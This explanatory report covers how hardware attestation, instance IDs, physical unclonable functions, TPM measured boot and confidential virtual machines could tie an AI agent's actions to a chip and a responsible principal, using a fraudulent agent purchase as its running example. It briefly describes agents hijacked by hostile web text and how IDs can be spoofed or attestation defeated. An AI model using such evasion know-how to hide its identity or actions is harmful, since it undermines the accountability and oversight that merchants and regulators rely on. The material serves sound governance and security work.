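# Tying accountability to individual AI agents through hardware attestation

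## What it means to identify one running agent

In hardware attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about itself and the software it has loaded, so that a remote party can check both. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages or buying things. People who work on computer security and AI governance have begun to ask whether attestation could give each running agent its own identity, tied to a particular model and settings, and whether that identity would help hold a person or company responsible for what the agent does.

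Suppose an agent orders goods from an online merchant using the card of someone who never agreed to the purchase. The merchant ships the goods, the cardholder disputes the charge, and the merchant bears the loss. The merchant now wants to know which agent placed the order and who is accountable for it. Here, being accountable means having to explain what happened and make good the loss, though law and political theory have longer definitions.

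Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that in every legal case about harm from an agent, the court will first have to find out which AI did it before it can hold anybody accountable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls for establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation.

### What the merchant already has

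The merchant's records will probably contain several things that look like an identity. One is the model's name, if the request included it. A name is only text, and any attacker can copy it, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Arbel and his co-authors imagine a household whose AI assistants try to speed up the wifi and end up connecting to other people's networks, including a defense contractor's. The best lead in the logs is an agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims as theirs.

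A model name can mislead even when it is reported honestly. The log format in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model that actually ran, which can differ. Even the correct name doesn't identify one running agent, since one model may serve many customers at once, just as "Boeing 747" identifies a type of aircraft and a tail number identifies a particular plane.

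An API token is a string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service. Chan and his co-authors note that a token usually belongs to a user or a device, and that it cannot link an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that static keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity" because anyone who obtains one can use it, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, and that only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own.

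A customer account separates one user's activity from another's, but it doesn't separate the activity of agents that share the account. If a customer runs ten agents through one account, the merchant sees one customer. If the customer has given an agent their password, the agent acts as the customer, and NIST observes that businesses serving consumers may struggle to tell the two apart. The fraudulent order could then appear in the records as an ordinary purchase by a customer who knew nothing about it.

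An IP address is little better as an identifier. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an address can change and that several internet users can share one. The machine behind the address may also change. According to Arbel and colleagues, a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips in different parts of the world.

### The instance as the unit

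*IDs for AI Systems* was the first extended treatment of identifying individual running agents, building on shorter discussions from the months before. Its unit is the **instance**, which Chan and colleagues define as an abstraction that corresponds to a context window (the text available to the model) and an initial user. For most purposes, an instance is one user's chat session. A *system* is the model together with the software that runs it, and all of its users share it.

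It makes sense to separate agents this way because what an agent does next depends on its own history: what its user told it, what it has read, whether it has malfunctioned, and whether somebody has hijacked it with hostile text planted on a web page. Another user's session doesn't affect this unless the two sessions interact or act on the same thing, such as a bank account. The agent that defrauded the merchant might run on exactly the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as thousands of agents that bought shoes that day without incident. Blaming or blocking the model would affect all of them.

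Copying makes the definition harder to apply. When a user asks a chatbot to regenerate a reply and then continues from both versions, the conversation has branched, and the 2024 paper treats the branches as separate instances because each can develop differently. Merging two instances also produces a new instance, since the originals may keep running. When a user reloads a saved session, the paper tentatively suggests keeping the old identity, because the old incidents still help to explain the new behaviour. These rules are sensible, but they are only conventions, and a user can get round them by pasting an old conversation into a new window.

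In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues widened the definition to suit agents better. They define an agent instance as an instantiation of the model and its basic supporting functions for a particular user, with its own interaction history, memory and set of tools. They compare it to the process ID an operating system uses to track each running program. A footnote adds that an instance need not correspond to a separate piece of equipment. This matters a good deal for any hardware-based scheme, because an operator can batch the requests of several instances on one processor, and a single conversation can spread over many processors. Identifying the chip therefore does not reliably identify the agent.

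Not everyone accepts that the instance is the right unit to count. Arbel and his co-authors distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to some human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. An agent that spawns seventeen copies of itself may be one actor or eighteen in the thick sense, and counting sessions is not enough to determine which. But the merchant's questions are mostly about thin identity, and the instance is useful for answering those. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends instance-level identifiers because without them, investigators cannot separate the actions of otherwise identical agents or sub-agents.

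### Identifier and attributes

In the 2024 scheme, an ID combines an **identifier** with **attributes**. The identifier is a unique string that refers to the instance. The paper suggests a simple form with two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one specific to a single instance. A fine-tuned version of a model would get a new shared part. An attribute is any information that might pertain to the instance. Some attributes concern only that instance, such as an earlier complaint about it or its system prompt (the standing instructions under which it runs). Others, such as safety evaluation results, apply to every copy. The ID can contain the attributes or link to them, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance and incident history.

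If the merchant's order carried the identifier, the complaint could cite it. The identifier's attributes might include the name of the deployer (the organization that runs the agent for its users) and, if another agent created this one, a link to that "ancestor" instance. Chan and his co-authors describe a similar case in which a user's agent creates sub-agents at several deployers to make scam phone calls, and the police follow the ancestor links back to the user. They note that investigators could often reach the same user by asking internet providers to trace addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The paper recommends limited experiments and lists large financial transactions among the settings where an ID is most worth having.

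### How an ID can fail

An ID that anybody can type is no improvement on a model name. For the merchant to rely on one, it has to arrive as its author created it, the author it names has to be the real author, and it has to belong to the agent that placed the order. Chan and colleagues derive a threat from each of these requirements:

- **Tampering.** An attacker changes the ID on its way to the merchant, for example by deleting a link to past incidents.
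- **ID spoofing.** An attacker makes up an ID and attributes it to a reputable deployer.
- **Instance spoofing.** An attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to an agent of their own.

Instance spoofing is the most awkward of these for the merchant because the deployer did issue the ID, but to a different agent. That agent's user may now face an accusation. The paper therefore advises against treating an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation.

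The merchant must also trust the author of the ID. The paper sets this condition aside as a social question, and cryptography cannot remove it, because a dishonest or careless deployer can sign a false description. The paper notes that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model. An ID pointing to that card would have been verifiable but out of date.

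### The cryptographic tools

Defences against the three threats use a few standard tools. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length digest of data that changes if any bit of the data changes, so comparing hashes is a quick way to check that two files are identical. A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A *certificate* is a signed statement from an authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. A *nonce* is a fresh random number that the checking party sends out. The signed reply must include it, so a recording of an old reply fails the check. A *root of trust* is the component that all later checks depend on and that must be trusted without verification, because nothing beneath it can check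 it.

Ordinary encrypted web connections already protect against most tampering, and signatures backed by certificates for the signing keys protect against ID spoofing. The 2024 paper suggests countering instance spoofing by cryptographically binding the ID to a particular output, as the C2PA standard binds claims about origin to a piece of content. Here the output would be the order.

All of this depends on keeping keys secret, but an ordinary key is a file that can be copied. Otsuka and colleagues stress that people can replicate a model checkpoint, a container image (a packaged program) or an API key indefinitely, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. They conclude that nobody can enforce that an instance is unique without some binding to hardware. This is the main argument for using chips. If the secret key sits inside a processor and cannot leave it, a thief who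 copies every file on the machine still cannot sign with that key. However, such a key only distinguishes one chip from another, so it is not enough by itself to distinguish two agents that share a chip.

Hardware could also fill a gap in the identity systems companies already use for running software. SPIFFE, one such framework, issues short-lived credentials to individual processes. Its standard implementation first checks properties of the requesting process, such as the hash of its container image. This identifies a running program fairly well, but Otsuka and his co-authors object that every current mechanism authenticates the container without examining the weights, the system prompt or what the agent is about to do. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its own design. It describes a customer-support agent sending one email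 over a connection that proves the agent's identity, then notes that nothing in the sequence establishes which model or which tool descriptions the agent consisted of.

### From chip to principal

A hardware-based identity has to connect the merchant's order to both a physical processor and a person or organization. That connection depends on several separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

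| Link | What the evidence must show | What the merchant would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | A genuine processor holds the signing key | The evidence comes from real hardware, not from a program imitating it |
| Software | That processor loaded particular software | Which program was running the agent |
| Weights and configuration | The software ran a particular model with particular prompts, tools and settings | Whether this was a standard shopping assistant or an altered one |
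| Instance | One running copy is distinct from others with the same weights and settings | Which of many identical assistants to ask about |
| Action | That copy sent this order | That the order did not come from another agent using a borrowed ID |
| Principal | A person or organization stands behind that copy | Whom to ask for an explanation and a refund |

Chip makers can give each processor its own secret, for example with circuits that exploit random variation in manufacturing. For the software link, a machine can send a signed list of hashes of what it has loaded, and it can run the agent in an isolated area that the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. The remaining links are less settled. Configuration is especially difficult because hostile text can change an agent's goal without changing its weights. Even with perfect proof of the model and the original system prompt, a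 merchant might not know why the agent placed an order.

Standards bodies have not got far with the question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, but do not yet answer, whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware, software or organizational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that. Their project focuses on agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage, so it does not cover the merchant. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments on the paper and invites more.

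Unlike the other links, the link to a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts, cannot be established by measuring a chip or a file. Somebody has to check a legal identity and record that it goes with a given agent, a process that Chan and colleagues (2025) call identity binding. The record need not be public. The merchant might learn only that a real person is responsible, while the name remains available to a court. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity system for agents in China and treats action-to-agent and agent-to-principal as two independently verifiable links that a legal proceeding joins. The paper adds that a definite principal is not always the responsible one. The fraudster may have registered the agent in the name of a straw man, in which case the record correctly identifies the registered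 principal, but that person did not commit the fraud.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for instance-level identifiers and also recommends that organizations assign responsibility in advance, by role or by system ownership, so that accountability does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. A deployer might then refund the merchant without learning which copy placed the order, though the merchant would still have to know which deployer to ask.

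## How a chip gets an identity of its own

The chain from the merchant's order to a responsible person starts with a processor that can prove which processor it is, and for that it needs its own secret. A chip maker can write a random number into each chip at the factory or build in a circuit that produces a different number on every chip.

### Writing the secret in at the factory

An e-fuse is a tiny link on a chip that the factory can permanently change with an electric current. A row of e-fuses can store a number without power. Intel uses e-fuses to store two secret keys in each processor that supports SGX, its technology for running programs in isolated areas of memory. One, the Root Seal Key, protects data that programs store on that machine. Intel states that it generates this key at random and removes all traces of it from its systems after burning it into the chip.

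The Root Provisioning Key matters more for identity. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a guide by an outside developer, a secure offline facility generates the key, and Intel stores a copy of every such key in a database. When a processor later requests a certificate, it includes a second key computed from its Root Provisioning Key. Intel computes the same key from its stored copy, and a match shows that the request came from an Intel processor.

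This works well, but the secret exists in both the processor and the database. A thief who obtained the database could in principle imitate any processor in it. Buyers also have to trust what Intel says about how it handles both keys, since an outsider can't check what a factory has deleted.

### Reading the secret from the silicon

A **physical unclonable function** (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation and so differs from chip to chip. Engineers have proposed more than 40 kinds. One of the simplest uses SRAM, the fast memory inside most processors. Each SRAM cell holds one bit, which settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, before any program writes to it. Slight differences between the cell's transistors determine the value. Most cells settle the same way every time, so the pattern works as a fingerprint for the chip.

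The factory first has to record the pattern, a step called enrolment. One reading isn't enough, because some cells are so evenly balanced that they start up as 0 or 1 at random. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a design that switches the chip on up to 300 times and lists the steadiest cells, so that later readings use only those.

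Engineers use the *fractional Hamming distance* to measure how well a PUF works. It is the share of positions at which two equally long bit strings differ. If two 128-bit readings differ at 8 positions, the distance is 8/128, or 6.25%. The **intra-chip distance**, between repeated readings of one chip, measures noise and should be close to 0%. The **inter-chip distance**, between readings from different chips, should be close to 50%, because two unrelated random strings differ at about half their positions.

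In *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) measured noise and inter-chip distance on 28 small circuit boards, half with one microcontroller model and half with a closely related model from the same product family. They averaged 50 readings at 25 °C to get a reference pattern for each board, then took new readings at 10, 25 and 50 °C. Average noise was 3.87% on one model and 4.24% on the other at 25 °C, and 5.35% and 7.72% at 50 °C, where the worst reading reached 11.4%. Cooling the boards to 10 °C also raised the noise, because noise depends on how far the temperature has moved since enrolment, when the reference was taken. The inter-chip distance stayed near 50% at all three temperatures. The researchers could not explain why two such similar models differed so much in noise, and they advise designers to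 test each model.

### Turning a noisy reading into a key

A cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless, so a chip cannot use the raw reading as its key. Chips usually use a **fuzzy extractor** instead, which produces the same key from any reading close enough to the enrolled one. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) divides it into a secure sketch, which recovers the enrolled response, and an extraction step, which turns that response into a key. The sketch uses *helper data* from enrolment, which the chip can store openly.

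For example, suppose the enrolled response is 10110. The factory randomly picks one of two codewords, 00000 or 11111. Say it picks 11111. It combines the codeword with the response using XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data, and the factory can now discard the response.

Later the chip powers up and reads 10010, with one bit wrong. XORing this reading with the helper data gives 11011. The nearest codeword is 11111, and XORing it with the helper data gives 10110, the enrolled response. A different chip might read 01100. The same steps would lead to the codeword 00000 and the response 01001, which is wrong.

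Error correction also reveals information about the response. In the example, anyone who sees the helper data knows that the response is either 10110 or 01001, so the five bits contain only one bit of secret. They contain even less if the memory's bits start as one value more often than the other. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) measured boards on which 59.6% of the bits started as 1. An attacker who knew this would guess 10110, since it has more 1s, and would be right about 60% of the time. A designer therefore has to correct enough errors for the chip to reproduce its response, while leaving enough of the response unknown to anyone who has read the helper data.

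Finally, the chip hashes the recovered response. The 2025 design uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and splits the 256-bit result into two keys. The chip can erase the keys after use and compute them again the next time it powers up.

### An illustration with 128 bits

To illustrate with round figures, suppose a response has 128 bits, a chip's own readings differ from its enrolled response in 5% of bits on average, and responses from different chips differ in 50%. Suppose also that each bit goes wrong independently, which is only approximately true of real memory.

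A new reading from the right chip will have about 6.4 wrong bits (128 × 0.05), and a reading from another chip will have about 64 (128 × 0.5). If the extractor can correct 8 errors, the right chip will still fail about one time in five. *PUF for the Commons* gives the usual target as one failure in a million. To meet it, the extractor has to correct 21 errors. The chance that a given other chip falls within 21 bits of the enrolled response is about 2 in 10¹⁵, so noise is a much bigger problem than mistaking one chip for another. If noise rose to 11.4%, the worst figure that Zeinzinger and colleagues recorded, about one reading in thirty from the right chip would fail.

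Correcting 21 errors also uses up most of the secret. A standard code that corrects 21 errors in 127 bits leaves only 29 bits unknown, or about 540 million possible keys, which a computer can try quickly. Hashing the result makes it longer but no harder to guess. Practical SRAM PUFs therefore read much more memory, usually hundreds of bytes.

Zeinzinger and colleagues tested an extractor on 128-bit responses enrolled at 25 °C. When it tolerated 5 wrong bits, it recovered the response at 25 °C but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C. Raising the tolerance to 8 bits made it work at all three temperatures but increased the helper data from 81 to 1,600 KiB. That growth comes from the unusual construction they tested, and they think conventional error-correcting codes suit small devices better. *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019) reports that,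 with such a code, the average error in the regenerated key was 0.2% on the same chip and about 48% on a different chip.

### When a PUF can be copied

The input to a PUF is called a challenge and the output a response. An SRAM PUF has few challenges because a challenge can only select which part of the memory to read. It is mainly useful for making a key that stays inside the chip.

Other PUFs accept an enormous number of challenges. In an *arbiter PUF*, two signals race along paths that the challenge selects, and the response depends on which arrives first. The factory can record many challenge-response pairs, and a verifier can later send the chip a few of those challenges and check its responses, using each pair only once. Researchers often call PUFs with few challenges "weak" and those with many "strong", but these terms refer to the number of challenges and are a poor guide to security.

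Having many challenges also creates a weakness, because the same few components produce every response. An attacker who sees enough challenge-response pairs may be able to train a model that predicts the others, and then use it to impersonate the chip. In 2015, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum used a device that cost about $25 to copy contactless cards that relied on a variant of the arbiter PUF.

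Designers have responded with more complicated circuits. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) cites several, including the interpose PUF, which its designers presented in 2018 as secure against the best machine-learning attacks of the time. It also cites 2024 work on attacking delay-based PUFs with very little prior knowledge. A circuit can have more challenges than anyone could try and still be easy to predict. Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, a survey of hardware security, lists resistance to prediction as an extra requirement for PUFs that answer challenges.

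A PUF that only generates an internal key avoids this attack because outsiders never see its responses, but software on the same chip might see them. Zeinzinger and colleagues warn that the chip must overwrite the start-up pattern after using it, or a program could read it from memory. The "unclonable" in the name refers to the circuit, and an attacker who obtains the key can copy it as easily as any other number.

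### From a secret to a certificate

The merchant can't tell a genuine processor's key from one that a fraudster made up, so the chip maker issues a certificate for the public key that matches the chip's secret signing key. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes how this works for server processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines from the computer that hosts them.

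The processor computes its signing key from the patch levels of its security software and what IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft internet standard, calls "a unique device secret." Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential computing software, lists four such patch levels, including those of the bootloader and microcode. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for the chip's key.

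To check a signature from the chip, the merchant's software needs to trust only AMD's root key. It can download the certificates from AMD, verify each one with the key above it, and check AMD's list of revoked certificates. If the certificates pass and the signature matches the key in the chip's certificate, a genuine AMD processor with software at those patch levels made it, unless somebody has extracted the key.

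AMD creates these certificates on request. Customers can get them for patch levels that AMD has not yet released, so that a later update goes smoothly. AMD must therefore be able to compute a chip's future public keys, which suggests that it, like Intel, keeps some secret material for each chip.

Intel's equivalent is the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines it as unique to a processor package or platform and to the security version of its hardware and software. It signs proofs that the machine's attestation keys came from genuine hardware.

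A PUF would change where the secret comes from, but the merchant would still need a certificate or some other trustworthy record of which chips are genuine. Microchip's *Secure Designs Using PolarFire Family* describes chips with both a PUF-based secret key and a certificate in X.509, the format websites use.

### What a Chip ID refers to

Since AMD's signing key depends on patch levels, it changes when the machine's owner installs an update. A merchant who compared only keys would mistake the updated processor for a different one. AMD's certificates therefore also contain a hardware ID that stays the same. It is 64 bytes on the Milan, Genoa and Siena processors, and 8 bytes on Turin and later ones, where it is a random public serial number. Knowing the ID doesn't let anyone sign as the chip. The ID can also appear as CHIP_ID in the statements the processor signs, though enclaive, a confidential-computing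 company, notes that it can be hidden, which makes a machine harder to track.

Intel's Platform Provisioning ID also stays the same across updates, but it may refer to more than one chip. A server can contain several processor packages, and Intel lets the owner register them as one platform, which other parties check as a whole. Intel gives each package its own registration key for this purpose.

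Some Intel platforms also have a Platform Instance Identity. The machine generates this ID on installation, and a factory reset can replace it, according to *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026). The ID therefore identifies a particular installation, and the same silicon could later have a different one. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a proposal by Intel engineers for a cloud provider to sign a statement that it owns the machine with a given ID.

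Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which have the chips made. Its Confidential Compute Architecture defines an instance ID that distinguishes one platform from another. But Arm doesn't run one factory or certificate service for all the chips that use its designs, so the merchant's software would have to recognize and trust the company behind each chip.

### Who uses PUFs

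The clearest public examples of PUF use are in smartcards and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Microchip's *Secure FPGAs and SoC FPGAs* states that its PolarFire SoC chips rely on keys derived from a PUF to start up. Altera, another FPGA maker, lists a PUF-based product called ChevinID that gives each device its own identity.

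There is much less public evidence of PUFs in the server processors and accelerators that run large AI models. Intel describes its root keys as fused in, and AMD's certificate specification doesn't specify where a processor's secret physically comes from. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest that future isolated computing environments could use PUFs to generate their root keys and depend less on manufacturers, so the practice probably isn't standard yet. Some companies may, however, use PUFs without announcing it.

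Fortaegis, a Dutch startup founded in October 2023, wants to bring PUFs to this market. In September 2026 it announced a $50 million funding round led by Serendipity Capital, an investment firm in Singapore. The company claims its design can establish trust across "millions of devices and agents" and is entirely safe from quantum computers, according to Evertiq's *Fortaegis raises $50M to accelerate deployment of secure compute* (2026). It also says its chips generate keys from the silicon without storing them permanently. Fortaegis works with roughly 25 companies, including ASML, the maker of chip-manufacturing machines, according to van der Ceelen's *Startup Fortaegis raises $50M for chip security* (2026). One of its projects with ASML and Eindhoven University of Technology is a security framework for autonomous AI systems.

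The company made its most interesting claim about identity earlier, in The Quantum Insider's *Startup Fortaegis Says Its Hardware is Ready For Today’s Security Challenges* (2025), where it said that its chips could authenticate one another without certificates, up to 100 times faster than traditional methods. Doing without certificates may well save time, but a PUF response shows only that a chip is the one somebody enrolled earlier. A merchant dealing with an unfamiliar chip would still need a trustworthy source to confirm that enrolment.

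These are Fortaegis's claims about products it has yet to make in volume. In May 2025 the company planned its first launches for late 2025 and early 2026, but it now expects to begin commercial production in 2027. Move the Needle's *AI agents need identities. Can those identities be anchored in silicon?* (2026) points out that established suppliers already sell hardware that protects keys. Fortaegis will have to show that attackers cannot predict its chips' fingerprints, and that the fingerprints stay readable as the chips age and as temperature and voltage change.

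### One chip, many agents

Suppose the merchant receives a valid certificate and a Chip ID with the fraudulent order. The merchant knows that a genuine processor signed something and can recognize that processor if it appears again. But the processor may well belong to a cloud company and serve many customers at once. *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains how an AMD processor reports how many encrypted virtual machines it can run simultaneously. The test results in *CoCo with AMD SEV* (2025) show a limit of 509 on one machine, and each virtual machine could run several agents. If the merchant blocked the chip, it would turn away every agent running on it.

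The fraudster's agent, meanwhile, could keep running on other hardware. A large model may already be spread over many processors, and a virtual machine can sometimes move from one computer to another while it runs. Edgeless Systems documents a setting in AMD's technology that controls whether a virtual machine may use a *migration agent*, a helper program for such moves. After a move, the AI agent would have the same memory and user but depend on a chip with a different ID.

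A chip identity can still help a service detect a stolen access token. Move the Needle gives the example of an attacker who copies an agent's token and uses it from another server. If the service also checks the hardware identity, it can tell that the request comes from the wrong machine. However, a legitimate agent that had just moved would also appear to be on the wrong machine until somebody updated the record of where it was running.

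## How a machine proves what software it is running

The merchant's certificate and Chip ID would look the same whether the processor was running the deployer's ordinary shopping assistant or a fraudster's altered copy, so the merchant also needs evidence about the software. **Remote attestation** is a procedure that lets a machine prove to a distant party what it is and what software it has loaded.

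Software can't prove on its own what a machine is running, because an altered assistant can report that it is the ordinary one. Antivirus programs had a similar problem in the late 1990s. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that malicious software with the same privileges as the antivirus program could disable it and stay hidden. Computer makers responded by adding a separate chip to hold a record of the machine's software that the software could not rewrite.

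### The roles

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for attestation systems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 9334. The document names five main roles, and one company can fill several of them.

| Role | What it does | Who it could be for the merchant |
|---|---|---|
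| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server running the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | The chip maker, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that acceptable software should produce | The company that built the agent's software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A specialist service, a cloud company or the merchant |
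| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The merchant |

Most of the evidence consists of *measurements*, which are hashes the machine records of software or data before or while loading it. The verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash of an approved version.

The result can reach the merchant in two ways. In the *passport model*, the server gets a signed result from the verifier in advance and shows it to each merchant. In the *background-check model*, the server sends its evidence to the merchant, who forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer contacts a job applicant's former employers. A passport saves time for an agent that visits many shops, but later shops receive an older result. A background check gives the merchant a new result and a choice of verifier, but it also gives the merchant the raw evidence, which may contain sensitive details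 about the server.

Either way, the merchant must still decide what to allow after the verifier has finished. Birkholz and his co-authors give the example of a company that uses attestation to control access to its network. It wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Similarly, proof that a shopping assistant is unaltered doesn't show that its user may charge a particular card.

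### Recording a start-up

The separate chip is a **Trusted Platform Module** (TPM), and most business PCs have had one since the early 2000s. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes its specification. The group wanted the chip to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so it designed a passive device that only responds to commands. A TPM cannot look through the computer's memory to see what is running, so other software has to send it measurements.

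The TPM keeps these measurements in *platform configuration registers*. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only *extend* the register with a new measurement, and the TPM then applies this rule:

**new value = hash(old value joined to the new measurement)**

Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software cannot remove a recorded measurement, because the hash is one-way.

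When the machine starts, each piece of code measures the next and extends a register before handing over control. The firmware, which runs first, measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. An altered bootloader could send the TPM a false measurement of the kernel. But by then the firmware has recorded the bootloader's hash, and the bootloader can't remove it.

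To see how one change affects the final value, suppose every value is a two-digit number and the register starts at 00. Instead of computing a real hash, the TPM writes the old value followed by the new measurement as a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder.

| Component | Measurement in a normal start-up | Register afterwards | Measurement with an altered bootloader | Register afterwards |
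|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 23 | 0023 → 23 | 23 | 0023 → 23 |
| Bootloader | 58 | 2358 → 30 | 59 | 2359 → 31 |
| Kernel | 46 | 3046 → 39 | 46 | 3146 → 42 |

The firmware and the kernel are the same both times, but the register ends at 42 instead of 39. The order matters too. Loading the normal kernel before the normal bootloader would give 15.

This toy hash is too easy to work backwards. If the register held 31, a fraudster could calculate that adding a false measurement of 43 would bring it to 39 and hide the alteration. Real registers use functions such as SHA-256, which nobody has published a practical way to work backwards.

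A register can combine thousands of measurements, but its final value doesn't show what they were, so the machine also keeps a log of them. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes how a verifier uses this log. The verifier recalculates the register's value from the log's entries and compares the result with the actual value. The values won't match if somebody has edited the log. If they match, the verifier compares each entry with its reference value.

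A TPM has several registers, so that updating one kind of software doesn't change the values for the others. By convention, most come in pairs, where the even-numbered register covers code and the odd-numbered one covers the related settings. For example, registers 0 and 1 cover the firmware, and 4 and 5 cover the program that loads the operating system.

The first code that runs is part of the root of trust, and Osborn and Challener recommend making it completely write-protected. Fedorkow and his co-authors warn that if this code recorded a false value, every later measurement would be in doubt.

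This process, called *measured boot*, records what software starts but doesn't stop altered software from running. *Secure boot* checks the bootloader's signature and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong. A TPM can also use the measured boot record to lock a key so that it works only when the registers hold certain values. Microsoft's BitLocker uses this to keep a disk encrypted if somebody has tampered with the bootloader.

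### The quote and the nonce

A register value is of no use to the merchant unless the TPM signs it. A **quote** is a set of measurements signed by a key that the hardware protects, known as the *attestation key*. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the TPM and asks for a quote.
3. The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result.
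4. The server returns the quote and the log.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the log, and then compares the log's entries with the reference values.

The software that carries these messages could be malicious, but it can't forge the TPM's signature. If it doesn't answer, the merchant can decline the order.

The nonce stops a fraudster who has replaced the ordinary assistant from reusing one of its old quotes. The standards require at least 64 bits of randomness, which gives about 18 billion billion possible nonces. Even a fraudster who had saved a million old quotes would have about one chance in 18 trillion of holding one with the right nonce.

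The nonce shows when the TPM signed the quote, but not when the machine took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues say that values in the evidence may be much older than the signature. Signed timestamps can instead give a separate time for each value, but they require a clock the verifier can trust, and many isolated computing environments have no such clock of their own.

### A common format for the answer

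Different chips produce evidence in different formats. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, which the IETF published as RFC 9711, defines a common format. A token is a signed list of named statements, called claims. The simplest example in the standard has five claims: a nonce, a permanent device number, a manufacturer number, the name of the software ("Acme IoT OS") and its version (3.1.4).

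Other claims would be more useful to the merchant:

- **Measurements** lists hashes or other descriptions of the software on the device.
- **Measurement results** reports how a comparison with reference values went. The possible answers are success, failure, not run and absent.
- **Debug status** shows whether anybody can use diagnostic tools on the device. Such tools may be able to read or change a program's memory after the machine has measured it.
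- **Uptime** gives the number of seconds since the last start, and a **boot seed** distinguishes one start-up from another.

All of these claims are optional, so a valid token can leave out what the merchant needs. An industry would have to agree on a *profile*, a document that specifies which claims a token must contain.

Under the standard, a token can describe a whole phone, a single chip or "an individual process", so it could in principle describe one running agent. However, the standard doesn't allow a token to describe a person or an organization, so a token can't link an agent to its principal.

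Lundblade and his co-authors also note that trust can be partial. A relying party might allow a payment only up to a limit. The merchant could accept small orders from any agent and ask for stronger evidence before shipping something expensive.

### Confidential virtual machines

A TPM's record covers the software on a whole machine, but an agent in the cloud usually runs on a machine that belongs to somebody else. The cloud company's *hypervisor*, the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines, can normally read and change each one's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the user's prompts, the model's replies and the model's weights as the data this exposes when a virtual machine runs a language model.

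A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's owner and operating system from reading or altering its contents. A **confidential virtual machine** is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and detects attempts to tamper with that memory. It also signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine started with. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Arm's is part of its Confidential Compute Architecture.

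The design aims to protect the agent from the cloud company's staff and software, other customers on the same computer, and people with physical access to it. This helps the merchant indirectly. If the key that signs the agent's orders exists only inside the confidential virtual machine, a cloud employee can't copy it and place orders in the agent's name, or change the agent's memory during a purchase.

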